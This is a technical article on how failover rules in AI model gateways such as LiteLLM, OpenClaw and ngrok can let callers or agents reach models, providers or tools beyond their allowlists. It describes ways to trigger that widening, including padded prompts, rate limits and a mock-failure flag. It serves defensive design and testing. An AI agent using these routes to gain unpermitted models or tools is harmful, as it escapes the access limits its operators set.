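# Allowlists and failover in AI model gateways: how fallback routing can widen what an agent may do

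## What do gateways, allowlists and failover rules do?

A model gateway, also called an LLM (large language model) proxy, is software that sits between applications and the companies that serve AI models. It authenticates callers, applies an organisation's policy and routes each request to a model. A caller is the user, team, key or agent on whose authority a request is made.

A gateway's allowlist specifies the models, tools or routes a caller may use and blocks everything else. A failover rule specifies a replacement so that requests still get answered when a model, provider or account stops working. The two can conflict if the gateway checks only the requested model against the allowlist, because failover can then send the request to a model the caller isn't allowed to use.

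This matters more for agents than for chatbots. An agent calls a model in a loop. It offers the model a list of tools, carries out the tool calls that come back and feeds the results into the next call, so whichever model answers is in effect choosing what the agent does. A coding agent's tools include shell commands and package installation on the developer's machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing these intermediaries, points out that each tool call the agent executes therefore carries the developer's own authority.

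### Why agents reach models through a gateway

Without a gateway, every application holds its own key for every provider. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, give four reasons why PayPal, their employer, built a gateway instead. Long-lived provider keys spread through applications, with no central place to revoke them. An application written for one provider's request format needs new code before it can fail over to a provider that uses a different one. Spending accumulates on separate keys with no overall budget. Each integration logs traffic and protects data in its own way, so the security team has no single place to look. As of September 2026, the PayPal gateway served more than 12,000 developers and over 100 models. It governs only models, and a companion system governs tools.

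A small team may not need a gateway. *Model Routing and LLM Gateways*, a guide from the developer conference series AI Engineer, calls direct integration with model providers reasonable when one application can enforce its own requirements. It also warns that a gateway concentrates authority and adds another service that can fail.

Companies can get a ready-made gateway, and failover is a standard feature. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of failover across providers, describes LiteLLM, an open-source proxy for over 100 providers; Portkey, which lets operators configure fallback chains (ordered lists of replacements); and OpenRouter, a commercial service that falls back automatically across its pool of providers.

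### One request from start to finish

When an agent requests model A, the gateway first authenticates the agent to establish whose request it is. At PayPal, the agent presents an internal credential, such as a developer's personal access token, and never holds a provider's key.

The next step is authorisation, which decides what that identity may do. The PayPal gateway reads the model's name from the request, looks it up in a registry of everything it serves, and checks whether the caller may use it. The gateway replies "not found" both when a model does not exist and when the caller may not use it, so a denied caller cannot learn that a restricted model exists. If the policy check itself breaks, the gateway denies the request. It obtains the provider's credential only after the access check.

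The gateway then picks a candidate, one of the places that could serve the request. In LiteLLM's *How Model Access Works*, an allowlist entry is a "model group", a name that can cover several deployments of a model at different addresses. A group can also include different models, which an operator may not expect. One sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* has a group called `chat` with one OpenAI model as first choice and a different one as backup, so a key with `chat` on its allowlist has permission for both.

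The next step is dispatch, in which the gateway sends the request to a particular candidate. It first attaches the provider's credential and translates the request into the provider's format. If an answer comes back, the gateway translates it into the format the agent expects, and the process ends.

If an error comes back instead, LiteLLM uses a separate fallback list for each of three kinds of error: content-policy refusals, prompts too long for the model, and everything else, including rate limits and server faults. Once the configured retries have failed, the gateway tries the fallbacks in the listed order, up to a maximum number, according to LiteLLM's *Fallback management*. It dispatches the request again for each candidate and returns the first successful reply to the agent, or an error if every candidate fails.

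The allowlist is set on the caller's key, while the fallback list is set in the router's configuration, which applies to everyone, so it is easy to write two lists that conflict. For example, LiteLLM's introductory page on model access shows a sample key that allows only `my-custom-model`, and later shows a fallback from `my-custom-model` to `my-other-model`, which the key does not list.

### What a second attempt changes

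A retry sends a failed request to the same model again. Failover changes the original choice by sending the request to a different model or provider, or with a different credential.

OpenClaw, an agent program that does its own failover, tries the least drastic options first. According to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, the program makes up to ten attempts at a rate-limited request on the same model, with growing waits between them. It then rotates credentials, switching to another stored key or login for the same provider, for example from a subscription to a pay-per-use key. This keeps the same model but bills a different account. The program sets a failed credential aside for 30 seconds, then a minute, then five minutes. It moves to another model only after credential rotation.

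Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a gateway that retries a failed OpenAI call with the same model on Microsoft's Azure when the call returns certain error codes. These include 401 and 403, which ordinarily mean that the provider rejected a credential or permission. AI Engineer advises stopping on such errors and fixing the credential or permission instead of working around the denial. Salesforce's choice is defensible if the rejected credential is the gateway's own and has expired, but the error code alone doesn't establish that.

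The same gateway has a circuit breaker, a switch that stops traffic to a failing service. If 40% or more of OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, all of it goes to Azure, and the breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. Many breakers also have a half-open state, in which a few trial requests test whether the service is back. While the breaker is open, requests go straight to the backup without failing first, so a permission check placed in the error-handling code would never run.

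Salesforce also documents what it calls delayed parallel retries. If the first call stalls, the gateway starts a second while the first is still running, uses whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other call. The gateway has then sent the prompt twice for one visible reply. If the second call went to a different provider, that provider would have received the prompt even if its answer wasn't used.

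| Mechanism | Model | Provider | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry on the same deployment | same | same | same |
| Retry elsewhere in a LiteLLM group | usually the same | may change | may change |
| Credential rotation (OpenClaw) | same | same | changes |
| Failover to Azure, per request or by circuit breaker (Salesforce) | same | changes | changes |
| Delayed parallel retry (Salesforce) | need not change | need not change | need not change |
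| Failover to another model | changes | may change | may change |

Whether any of these breaks a rule depends on what the rule lists. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) defines a route as the combination of provider, model, account and network address. Rotating credentials can never break an allowlist of models, but it can break an allowlist of routes, and so can Salesforce's move to Azure. A company that has cleared only one provider to receive customer data has a rule of this stricter kind, whether or not anyone has entered it into the gateway.

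### Authorised set, reachable set and widening

Three definitions make the problem exact. For a caller c:

- Auth(c), the authorised set, is everything the policy permits c to use.
- Reach(c), the reachable set, is everything c's requests can end up using once all retries and failovers count.
- Widening(c) = Reach(c) ∖ Auth(c), the part of the reachable set that lies outside the authorised set.

This example has four models, A, B, C and D. The caller c may use A and B, so Auth(c) = {A, B}. The router has two fallback rules: if A fails, it tries B and then C; if C fails, it tries D. If F(x) lists the replacements for x in order, then F(A) = (B, C), F(C) = (D), and F(B) and F(D) are empty. The gateway checks the allowlist once, when the request comes in.

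A request for C or D gets a denial at the door. A request for B can only reach B. A request for A passes the check, and if A fails the gateway tries B, and if B fails too it tries C. What happens when C fails depends on the gateway. If it uses only the list that belongs to the model the caller asked for, it stops there:

Reach(c) = {A, B} ∪ F(A) ∪ F(B) = {A, B, C}, and Widening(c) = {C}.

If the gateway follows chains transitively, it looks up each replacement's own replacements as well. To compute the reachable set, start from {A, B}, add F(x) for every x in the set, and repeat until nothing new appears. Now C brings in D:

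Reach(c) = {A, B, C, D}, and Widening(c) = {C, D}.

| How the gateway follows the rules | Reachable set | Widening |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model's own list only | {A, B, C} | {C} |
| Chains followed transitively | {A, B, C, D} | {C, D} |
| Either way, with an allowlist check before every dispatch | {A, B} | empty |

Real gateways differ on this point. In a copy of LiteLLM's fallback code stored by the genetics project GeneNetwork, each replacement goes back through the fallback routine, so chains are transitive up to a cap. The code counts B as the first attempt, C as the second and D as the third. It compares the count with the cap before opening a new list, so a cap of 3 lets the request reach D and a cap of 2 does not. ZeroClaw Labs sets *MAX_FALLBACK_DEPTH* to 3 to stop a very long chain from crashing its program at startup. D is only two links below A, so that limit would not exclude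 it. OpenClaw instead builds a flat list, with the requested model first and the configured fallbacks after it, and by default it appends the configured primary model at the end. These limits bound how much work a failing request can cause. They also change which models the request can reach, though they have nothing to do with permission.

The reachable set also doesn't show how likely the caller is to get each model. The caller gets C only if A and B both fail, and D only if A, B and C all fail. If A, B and C run on one provider, a single outage there is enough to send the caller to D.

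Operators write some failover rules, but LiteLLM also lets a client name fallbacks in its own request. If a gateway accepted such a list and checked only the first choice, A, against the allowlist, F(A) would be whatever models the caller listed. The reachable set would then include every model the gateway serves, because the caller could list any of them and reach it if A failed.

### Complete mediation, and the gap between check and use

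In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles for controlling access. One of them, complete mediation, reads: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." It covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so it applies to failover, which is a form of recovery. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A gateway that checks model A and then sends the request to model C breaks the rule. This is slightly worse than remembering an earlier result, because the gateway applies the result for one model to another.

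The allowlist follows a second of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, which means starting from no access and listing what is permitted. A gateway can apply this principle when a request arrives and still lack complete mediation when it routes the request. Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that direct permissions do not fully determine who can get access. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could access a file, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access, then whether he could change who has access, then whether he could change who may make that change, and so on. A gateway's reachable set similarly accounts for indirect access, in this case through fallback rules.

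A related idea is the gap between time of check and time of use. A program checks something that then changes before the program acts on it, so the check no longer covers the act. The usual examples involve an outside change. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied agents that validate a file or a reply from another service, which then changes before they use it. On agents running everyday tasks, their three defences combined cut the rate of such vulnerabilities only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, counts only two papers on the problem, *Mind the Gap* and one about web pages that change between a browser agent's plan and its click.

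A gateway's ordinary response to an error is to replace the model's name after the allowlist check, so the name can change without anyone tampering with the request. In GeneNetwork's copy of LiteLLM's code, a single line overwrites the `model` field before the gateway retries the request.

LiteLLM's budget control shows the gap. The gateway used to check a caller's budget only once, at authentication, against the model the caller asked for, before it picked any fallback. Requests for a model with a price of zero skip that check, so a caller who had spent the whole allowance could ask for a free model and, if it failed, be routed to a paid one with no cap in force. LiteLLM now checks the key's and the user's budgets again before each fallback. But the second check still has a smaller time-of-check problem, because it reads the spending total without reserving money. Several fallbacks running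 at the same time can each pass the check and together exceed the cap.

Permissions can also change while a request waits, even if the model stays the same. Over ten attempts, with waits of up to 30 seconds, an administrator has time to revoke a key. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same dilemma when a user loses permission to a file while using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may also do harm. For gateways, AI Engineer favors rechecking current permission before every alternate attempt.

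### Why widening is silent

When C answers the caller in the example, the reply looks like any other, because the gateway is designed to make providers look alike. Wang and Tian include hiding a fallback among the things that a malicious or misconfigured gateway can do while returning a normal response.

A client cannot easily tell from outside which model a gateway has used. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested 10 commercial gateways and found some silently substituting one model for another. They asked each model mathematics, science and geography questions and trained classifiers to recognise it by its accuracy and habits of reasoning, because a gateway can easily fake the answer when a model is asked to identify itself. The gateways were resellers, which may save money by switching models, so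 the result does not show how often requests reach models outside an allowlist. It does suggest that an ordinary application, which runs no such tests, would not notice a substitution.

The operator is better placed than the caller to notice a fallback. LiteLLM records the model group the caller originally requested and the number of attempted fallbacks in its spending logs, and Salesforce's customers can see the model interactions in their audit logs. But someone has to compare those records with the allowlist, without an error to prompt them.

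Saltzer and Schroeder noticed that a mistake that wrongly refuses access comes to light quickly, because someone complains, while one that wrongly grants access can go unnoticed in normal use. Failover makes this worse because it rarely runs in normal use. Salesforce says provider outages happen at least once or twice a quarter. An administrator who tests the allowlist by requesting C when no provider is down will get a denial and reasonably conclude that the allowlist works.

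### When the operator means it

Some operators want fallbacks to go outside the allowlist because an answer from an unlisted model may be better for the business than no answer. The person who configured the fallback may have chosen this deliberately. By default, OpenClaw exempts configured fallbacks from its model allowlist as "explicit operator intent", and LiteLLM has a setting that turns off its check on fallbacks.

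Manual failover is the clearest case of someone deliberately choosing the replacement model. Engineers following GitLab's *AI Gateway* runbook can override a feature's default models while a provider is down. This takes about two to five minutes, instead of the usual 30 to 60 for a configuration change. They record the override in a change request, so anyone can look up who chose the replacement and when, and they remove it once the incident is over.

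An operator who deliberately exempts a route changes the authorised set and can state this in the policy. Wang and Tian keep one list of routes where a request may start and a larger list of all the routes it may use. They also specify which failures permit each move. In the example, the operator could allow requests to start at A or B and fall back to C. Falling back to C would then no longer count as widening, although the caller still could not request C directly.

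Approving C as a backup for A does not mean the operator has also approved D, and whoever wrote the rule from C to D may have been thinking only of C's regular callers. Two deliberate rules can therefore create a path from A to D that nobody chose.

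## Are fallback models checked against the caller's allowlist?

Whether fallback models are checked depends on the gateway and, for LiteLLM, on the version. LiteLLM now checks each fallback against the caller's allowlist before trying it, but earlier releases did not. OpenClaw deliberately leaves its configured fallbacks unchecked. ngrok's AI gateway lets a request fall back only to models that the caller's key permits.

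The risk depends on who wrote the fallback list. A caller who writes one could use it to get around the allowlist. An administrator has the authority to grant any model, but may write a fallback rule for a whole gateway without thinking about every caller it affects.

### What counts as a caller's allowlist

In LiteLLM, a caller's allowlist is usually several lists combined. According to LiteLLM's *How Key-Based Auth Works*, a key that belongs to a team must satisfy the key's own list, the team's list and any list for that particular team member. If K, T and M are the models on those lists, then

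Auth(c) = K ∩ T ∩ M.

For example, if the key lists only `gpt-6.1-sol` and the team lists only `azure-gpt-3.5`, the caller can't use either model.

An empty list in LiteLLM places no restriction at its level, so in the formula it counts as every model on the gateway. Bifrost, another gateway, denies every model when the list is empty. An operator who moved from Bifrost to LiteLLM and left the same field blank would therefore allow every model where Bifrost had allowed none.

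A list can also contain an access group, which is a label for a set of models. LiteLLM looks up the models with that label when a request comes in, so an administrator who adds a model to the group gives it to every key that has the label. The authorised set can therefore change without anyone editing the key or the fallback rules, which is one reason to check permission again at each fallback. Some groups can also grant a key a model outside its team's list, so the formula above is exact only for plain lists.

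The gateway's master key has no model allowlist, so an administrator who tests failover with it won't see the gateway deny a fallback for lack of model permission, even if it would deny the same fallback to an ordinary caller.

### Fallbacks that the client sends

LiteLLM lets a client name its own fallbacks in a request's `fallbacks` field. Its authentication code originally checked only the requested model against the key's allowlist, but LiteLLM's developers later changed it to check every model in that field too. If any of them is not allowed, LiteLLM rejects the whole request, even if the requested model is working.

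The developers tested this change by creating a key for `gpt-3.5-turbo` and sending a request with `gpt-instruct` as the fallback. The request had to return an answer if the key also covered `gpt-instruct` and an error if it did not. Any error counted as the expected error, so the test would also have passed if the request had failed for an unrelated reason.

The test triggered the fallback without a real outage by including a flag, `mock_testing_fallbacks`, that made the router raise an artificial error. Ordinary clients could send this flag too, so before the change, a caller with permission for one model could probably have reached any other model on the gateway with a single request.

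The gateway has discarded the flag since version 1.85.0, which LiteLLM's *Release Notes* (2026) date to May 16.

### Fallbacks that the administrator sets

LiteLLM has a separate check for fallbacks set in the router's configuration, because those names never appear in the request and checking the client's list would miss them. Before the router tries a fallback, it checks whether the caller's key, team and project may use that model. If not, it skips to the next one. If no permitted fallback remains, the caller gets the original model's error.

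LiteLLM's documentation illustrates this with a router that falls back from `gpt-5.6` to `claude-sonnet-5`. When `gpt-5.6` fails, a caller whose key covers both models gets an answer from Claude, while a caller whose key covers only the OpenAI model gets OpenAI's error. In the earlier example with models A to D, if A and B both failed, the router would skip C and return the error from A.

LiteLLM thus rejects a request when the client's own fallback list contains a forbidden model, but only skips a forbidden model in the administrator's list. This difference makes sense because a client can correct the list it sent but can't change the router's configuration. If a forbidden model in the administrator's list also caused a rejection, a client with permission for model A but not for one of its fallbacks could never use A, even when A was working.

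The check covers the general fallback list, the lists for long prompts and content-policy refusals, and a default list, which applies to any model without its own list. The check matters most for the default list, where a single line in LiteLLM's sample configuration makes `claude-opus` the fallback for every model on the gateway. Without a permission check, that line would let almost every caller reach `claude-opus`.

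If the router can't look up the caller's permissions, it skips the fallback, so the check fails closed. The check doesn't restrict requests without a caller's key, such as the gateway's own health checks. It also can't stop failover within a model group, because it compares the names of groups.

LiteLLM's *config_settings*, the reference for the gateway's options, confirms that the check is on by default. It gives a starting version for many other options but not this one, so an operator can't tell from the version number whether an older installation has the check. The surest way to find out is to cause a provider error in a test environment and send a request with a restricted key. If the fallback model responds, the installation lacks the check or someone has turned it off.

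An operator who can't upgrade can set `disable_fallbacks` on the restricted keys. Callers using those keys then get the original model's error whenever it fails, even if they are allowed to use one of the fallbacks.

Before anything fails, administrators can also check whether fallbacks would widen a key's access. LiteLLM's *Restrict Model Access* explains that the gateway can list each model's fallbacks, which an administrator can compare with the key's allowlist. Each query covers only one type of fallback, so an administrator who checks only the general list will miss any extra models on the list for long prompts.

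### Failures that a caller can cause

So far, failover has mostly depended on a provider going down, which a caller can't arrange. But some failures are within the caller's control.

The simplest way to trigger a fallback is to send a prompt that is too long for the requested model. The router then uses its fallback list for long prompts, which usually contains a larger model. In a release without the permission check on fallback models, a caller could pad a prompt to reach a model that isn't on their allowlist.

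By default, when a caller exceeds the gateway's own rate limit for a model, LiteLLM tries that model's fallbacks instead of rejecting the request. A setting makes LiteLLM return an error to the caller instead.

Spending can also trigger a switch. LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* describes a feature, available since version 1.92.0 in July 2026, that lets an administrator give a key a spending cap for each model and a list of replacements to use once a model reaches its cap. The authentication layer makes the switch before the router runs. The gateway sends the request to the first replacement still under its cap, without notifying the caller. If every replacement is over its cap, the caller gets a budget error.

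In one of LiteLLM's examples, a key can spend $5 a day on `gpt-6.1-sol`, then $2 on `claude-sonnet-5`, then $1 on `gpt-6-luna`, so the caller can spend about $8 a day before getting an error. But the budget check treats a replacement model without a cap as unlimited. In another example, a key can spend one cent a day on a small Claude model before it is switched to `gpt-6.1-sol`, which has no cap. Unless another budget applies, the caller can then use `gpt-6.1-sol` without limit.

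LiteLLM's documentation doesn't make clear whether a model substituted for budget reasons must also be on the key's allowlist. The sample keys have no allowlist, so they don't show what happens. If the gateway changes the model's name before it checks the allowlist, the check covers the replacement. If it changes the name afterwards, the replacement is used without being checked, as in other kinds of failover with this gap. An administrator who relies on both features should test them together.

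An accident is less likely here than with router fallbacks, because the allowlist and the replacements are settings on the same key. Someone could still tighten the allowlist later and forget to update the replacements. Other gateways have similar features. Zuplo's *Fallback Model*, for example, has separate settings for the model to use after a provider error and the model to use when a caller reaches a usage limit.

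### Why OpenClaw exempts fallbacks

OpenClaw's allowlist works more like a menu than a security boundary. According to an older version of its documentation, the setting that holds the allowlist also lists the available models and their short names. The allowlist applies when someone chooses a model by hand, for example with the `/model` command. If the model isn't on the list, OpenClaw returns a "not allowed" error before the agent replies.

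Configured fallbacks are exempt from the list, because OpenClaw treats them as the operator's explicit choice.

Whether OpenClaw uses the fallbacks at all depends on how the current model was chosen:

| Source of the current model | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The default in the configuration | OpenClaw tries the configured fallbacks |
| A setting for one particular agent | The run fails, unless that agent has its own fallback list |
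| A user's choice for the session | The run fails |
| A setting for a scheduled job | OpenClaw tries the configured fallbacks, unless the job has its own list |

The rule for particular agents used to be looser. In the older documentation, an agent with its own model still used the shared fallbacks.

A user's choice is strict because the user asked for that exact model, so if it fails, OpenClaw reports the failure rather than switching to another model. OpenClaw's example is `/model ollama/qwen3.5:27b`, which selects a model through Ollama, a program for running models locally. Someone might choose a local model to keep a conversation off other companies' servers, and falling back to a cloud model would send the conversation to one.

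Suppose the allowlist contains A and B, the default model is A, and the only configured fallback is C. A user who types `/model C` gets an error, and a user who chooses B gets B or a failure. But a user who stays with the default can get C if A fails. Failover therefore happens only when the user hasn't chosen a model, which is also when the allowlist doesn't apply.

An operator can turn off failover with an empty list, `fallbacks: []`, which also stops OpenClaw from adding the configured default model to the end of the chain. If the operator leaves the setting out, an agent without its own list for the default model inherits the shared one.

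OpenClaw has also changed how long a fallback lasts. Versions 2026.4.26 to 2026.6.0 stored the fallback in the session, so the next message went to it too. A short outage could leave a session on the fallback long after the provider had recovered, until someone reset the session. Since version 2026.6.1, OpenClaw clears the stored fallback once the original model recovers, which it checks every five minutes.

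In current versions, the fallback lasts for one turn, and the next turn starts again from the selected model. Fallback can still reach the same models, but a conversation spends less time on a model outside the allowlist.

In a private conversation, OpenClaw also posts a notice that names the fallback model and the selected model and gives the reason for the switch. It leaves this notice out of group chats and channels, where several people may be relying on the answer.

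### Filtering before the router chooses

ngrok checks an access key's permissions before it sends a request to any provider, and every model in a fallback request must be one that the key permits. If the key covers the first choice but not the fallback, the gateway can't use the fallback. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the gateway rejects such a request immediately or just ignores the forbidden model. This affects how often callers see errors, but there is no widening in either case.

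A gateway can also remove forbidden models before its router chooses one. Replit's *Enterprise model controls* describes automatic routing that picks only from models that the company's account and workspace policies authorise.

Bernstein, a tool that assigns coding tasks to AI agents, takes this approach with providers in its *Model Routing Policy*. The policy is meant for companies with rules such as "Code never leaves Anthropic". If ten providers exist and the policy denies two, the router chooses among the remaining eight. If the policy allows only Anthropic and Ollama, a task can move from Anthropic to Ollama, but if both are down it fails with an error. This design is appealing because the router can't choose a provider that isn't in its list, so nobody has to remember to put a check in the failover code.

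Filtering the list of models works only if failover uses the same filtered list. Bernstein has a separate component for switching between agents after a rate limit, timeout or API error. It goes through Opus, Sonnet, Codex, Gemini and Qwen in that fixed order and picks the first one that is available and capable enough for the task. The documentation says that Bernstein's normal choice between cheaper and more expensive Claude models stays within the policy, but it doesn't say whether failover does.

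If the component doesn't apply the policy, a company that allows only Anthropic could have its code sent to OpenAI's Codex when both Claude models are unavailable. Bernstein's documentation says that "if a policy says 'only anthropic', only anthropic is used", which suggests that its developers intend the policy to cover failover. The command that validates a configuration checks for problems such as a preferred provider on the deny list, but the documentation doesn't mention any check of the failover order. A company with strict rules about its code should test this case.

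### Provider, region and data limits

A fallback can satisfy a model allowlist and still send data somewhere it shouldn't go, because several companies may serve the same model in different countries and under different data retention rules.

OpenRouter lets a client limit a request to providers that don't collect user data, or to endpoints that don't retain prompts. If no provider meets the limit on data collection, OpenRouter returns an error. As worded, both limits apply to every endpoint the request might use, which should include endpoints for fallback models. But the client has to set these limits, because by default OpenRouter may use providers that store data and train on it.

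According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, a client's preferred speed affects which endpoint OpenRouter tries first but never stops a request, while a maximum price can stop one. A client can prevent any change of provider by turning off provider fallbacks. If the original provider then fails, OpenRouter returns that provider's error.

One OpenRouter option makes it especially risky to check only the first model against the allowlist. Normally, OpenRouter tries every endpoint for the first model before moving to a fallback. A client can instead have it rank the endpoints for all the listed models together. A fallback model with a faster endpoint could then answer first, even though nothing has failed.

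Limits on providers can also cause a router to switch models. cortecs' *Model Fallback* describes a router that does this when no provider of the requested model fits the project's settings, such as a list of allowed providers or a requirement to stay within the EU. The prompt can then stay in a permitted region while the model changes. If the organisation restricts models as well as regions, the router has to check the fallback against both restrictions.

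LiteLLM also has a region filter, but the operator must turn on pre-call checks and label any deployment whose region LiteLLM can't infer. A fallback must pass the router's other checks, so this filter applies to it too. LiteLLM can also reserve a deployment for certain teams at certain hours. The router then sends other teams' requests to another deployment in the same group, or rejects them if every deployment is reserved.

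These limits may stop applying when requests move from one router to another. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has settings for allowed providers and data collection. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* warns that these settings have no effect on the company's own service, Nous Portal, which chooses providers itself. If an operator set up failover from OpenRouter to Nous Portal, the limits would stop working after the switch, even though the agent's configuration would still show them.

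### Should fallbacks be exempt?

The main argument for exempting fallbacks is that the operator wrote both lists, so enforcing the allowlist would override the operator's choice of backup during an outage. According to LiteLLM's upgrade notes, callers who relied on an unlisted fallback will start getting errors once the check is on.

There is also a security argument for exempting fallbacks from the check. An operator may want callers to have C in an emergency but not be able to choose it at other times. LiteLLM's documentation offers two ways to keep such a fallback working. The administrator can add C to the caller's allowlist, which lets the caller request C at any time, or turn off the check for the whole gateway. A strict check can therefore lead administrators to grant more access than they intended. Wang and Tian's separate lists for where a request may start and where it may go would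 avoid this.

The argument against exempting fallback models from the allowlist check is that many callers can share one fallback chain. Suppose that team X may use A and C, while team Y may use only A because its contract forbids sending customer data to the company that runs C. An administrator deliberately adds C as a fallback for A, but with only team X in mind. Team Y's contract still applies when A is down. LiteLLM lets administrators set different fallbacks for each key and team, which would solve the problem if they remembered to do it for every restricted caller.

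The exemption is also harder to defend when callers can cause the failure themselves. Allowing C only in an emergency is sensible for an outage, but it does little to restrict a caller who can trigger the fallback with a long prompt.

The exemption seems reasonable for someone who runs OpenClaw alone, because the operator and the user are the same person and they see a notice when the model switches. For a gateway that serves many teams, the check should be on by default, with exceptions for particular callers and fallbacks. LiteLLM's current default is right, but its option to disable the check is too broad.

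| Gateway and type of fallback | Who writes the list | When the gateway checks permission | What happens to a forbidden candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, configured fallbacks | Operator | Never | OpenClaw can use it |
| LiteLLM, fallbacks in the request | Caller | At authentication | LiteLLM rejects the whole request |
| LiteLLM, router fallbacks, current default | Administrator | Before each fallback | The router skips it |
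| LiteLLM, router fallbacks, earlier releases | Administrator | Never | The router can use it |
| LiteLLM, budget fallbacks | Whoever sets up the key | Budget at authentication; allowlist unclear | Unclear |
| ngrok, fallbacks in the request | Caller | Before routing | The gateway can't use it |
| Bernstein, normal routing | Router chooses from registered providers | Before routing | The policy removes it |
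| Bernstein, failover between agents | Developers, as a fixed order | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenRouter, limits on data collection | Caller | During routing | OpenRouter excludes it, with an error if none remain |

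## Can switching models give an agent more tools?

Switching models can give an agent more tools if its tools depend on which model is in use. OpenClaw rebuilds its tool list for each model it tries. If the fallback model has a longer list than the first model, an outage gives the agent extra tools. This can happen even when every rule in the configuration only removes tools.

### How OpenClaw builds a tool list

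OpenClaw starts from a profile, a named set of tools. OpenClaw's *Configuration* lists four profiles. `minimal` contains only a tool that reports the session's status, `messaging` covers sending messages and looking at other sessions, `coding` includes file, shell and web tools, and `full` has no restriction. New local installations get `coding`.

Further layers then remove tools. Operators can use `tools.byProvider` to set a narrower profile or an allowlist for one provider or model, which OpenClaw describes as a way to "further restrict" tools. They can also write allow and deny lists for the whole installation, one agent or one chat group. If the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its tools can access, a separate sandbox list must also permit the tool. *24 函数级剖析*, a Chinese-language guide to OpenClaw's code, describes seven filtering steps, from the profile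 to the chat group, each applied to the result of the one before.

The list for a model m is therefore an intersection. If B is the base profile, R(m) is what the `byProvider` rule for m permits, and O is what all the other layers permit, then

Tools(m) = B ∩ R(m) ∩ O.

If the operator has written no rule for m, R(m) contains every tool. A `byProvider` rule can't give a model a tool that B lacks, so every model's list is a subset of B. But the fallback's list doesn't have to be a subset of the first model's list, so a failover can give the agent tools it didn't have with the first model.

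### Five tools and two providers

Suppose the base set has five tools: `read` and `write` for files, `exec` for shell commands, `message` for sending messages, and `sessions_list` for listing the agent's conversations. The operator limits provider P to `message` and `sessions_list` and writes no rule for provider Q.

If P is the first choice, the agent starts with `message` and `sessions_list`. When P goes down and the program recomputes the list for Q, the agent gains `read`, `write` and `exec`. Gaining `exec` alone would be almost as bad, because a shell command can usually read and write files.

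Keeping the list the agent started with works here, but fails if the order of the providers is reversed. If Q is the first choice, the agent starts with all five tools, and it still has all five after switching to P, whose rule forbids three of them.

| First choice and fallback | List recomputed at failover | List carried over | Intersection of both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | all five, three more than before | `message`, `sessions_list` | `message`, `sessions_list` |
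| Q, then P | `message`, `sessions_list` | all five, three more than P's rule permits | `message`, `sessions_list` |

Carrying the list over to P clearly breaks a rule. Recomputing it for Q is more debatable, because it depends on why the operator limited P. If the operator trusts Q's model with a shell but not P's, then Q may use `exec` and the failover hasn't widened the agent's access. But the operator may have wanted the agent itself to have no shell, and limited P because it was the model the agent always used. In that case `exec` is outside the authorised set, and the failover has widened the agent's access.

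An operator can use a `byProvider` rule to express only the first of these intentions. For the second, the operator should put the limit in the agent's own allowlist, which stays the same whichever model handles the request.

### The intersection rule and its cost

A rule is safe under both readings only if it never gives a model a tool that the model's own rules deny and never lets a failover add a tool.

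Take a fallback chain m₁, …, mₙ and suppose the agent keeps one list S throughout. The first requirement means that S must be a subset of Tools(mᵢ) for every model in the chain. The largest such list is

S = Tools(m₁) ∩ Tools(m₂) ∩ … ∩ Tools(mₙ).

Since S never changes, the second requirement holds too.

The drawback is that the agent loses tools even when nothing has failed. With Q first and P as a fallback, it would go without `read`, `write` and `exec` on every request because of an outage that might come once a quarter. A cheaper version takes the intersection only over the models tried so far:

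S₁ = Tools(m₁), and Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ ∩ Tools(mₖ).

The agent then has all five tools until Q fails, and only two after that. It can now lose a tool halfway through a job, for instance after changing one of two files that have to match.

An intersection can also be empty. The sample configuration in OpenClaw's documentation uses the `coding` profile, limits one Google provider to `minimal`, and limits `openai/gpt-5.4` to the file tools and `sessions_list`. Each rule is reasonable alone, but an agent with both in its fallback chain would have no tools, because the Google models get only the session-status tool, which isn't on the list for `gpt-5.4`. The agent could still answer questions, but for most agent work an error would be more useful.

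### What OpenClaw does at failover

OpenClaw recomputes the tool list when it fails over to another model. According to its *Pi integration architecture*, the function that makes a single attempt also creates the session, with the model and tools as inputs. The failover code starts a new attempt for each candidate, with that candidate's provider and model. *Tool Policy*, a developer's notes on the code, also lists the current provider as an input to the tool filter. In the five-tool example, OpenClaw would therefore add three tools when P fails over to Q, and correctly remove three when Q fails over to P.

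One of OpenClaw's failover tests shows how this can go unnoticed. The test simulates an overload error from the first provider, then checks that the second attempt goes to the second provider. But it replaces the attempt function with a stand-in that never builds a tool list, so the test would pass no matter which tools the fallback received.

OpenClaw's developers have since moved this code, and *Agent runtime architecture* describes the new layout. Someone running a current version can check the behaviour by forcing a failover from a provider with a strict rule and looking at the tools in the request sent to the fallback.

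Two features of OpenClaw's failover limit the harm. The agent returns to its first model, and so to the short list, on the next turn, although any files it has changed stay changed. OpenClaw also doesn't switch models when a prompt is too long, so a user can't get more tools by padding a prompt. But rate limits can still lead to failover, so someone who can flood the agent with messages might be able to cause a switch.

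The tool list can also grow without any `byProvider` rule. OpenClaw's `apply_patch` tool edits files, and an earlier version of the code offers it only to OpenAI's models, where it is on by default. Denying `write` doesn't deny `apply_patch`. If an operator whose agent runs on Claude denies `write`, `edit` and every shell tool, then confirms that the agent can't change files, a failover to an OpenAI model would add `apply_patch` and let the agent change files again. OpenClaw's documentation advises operators to deny the whole group of file tools or to deny by name each one that can modify a file.

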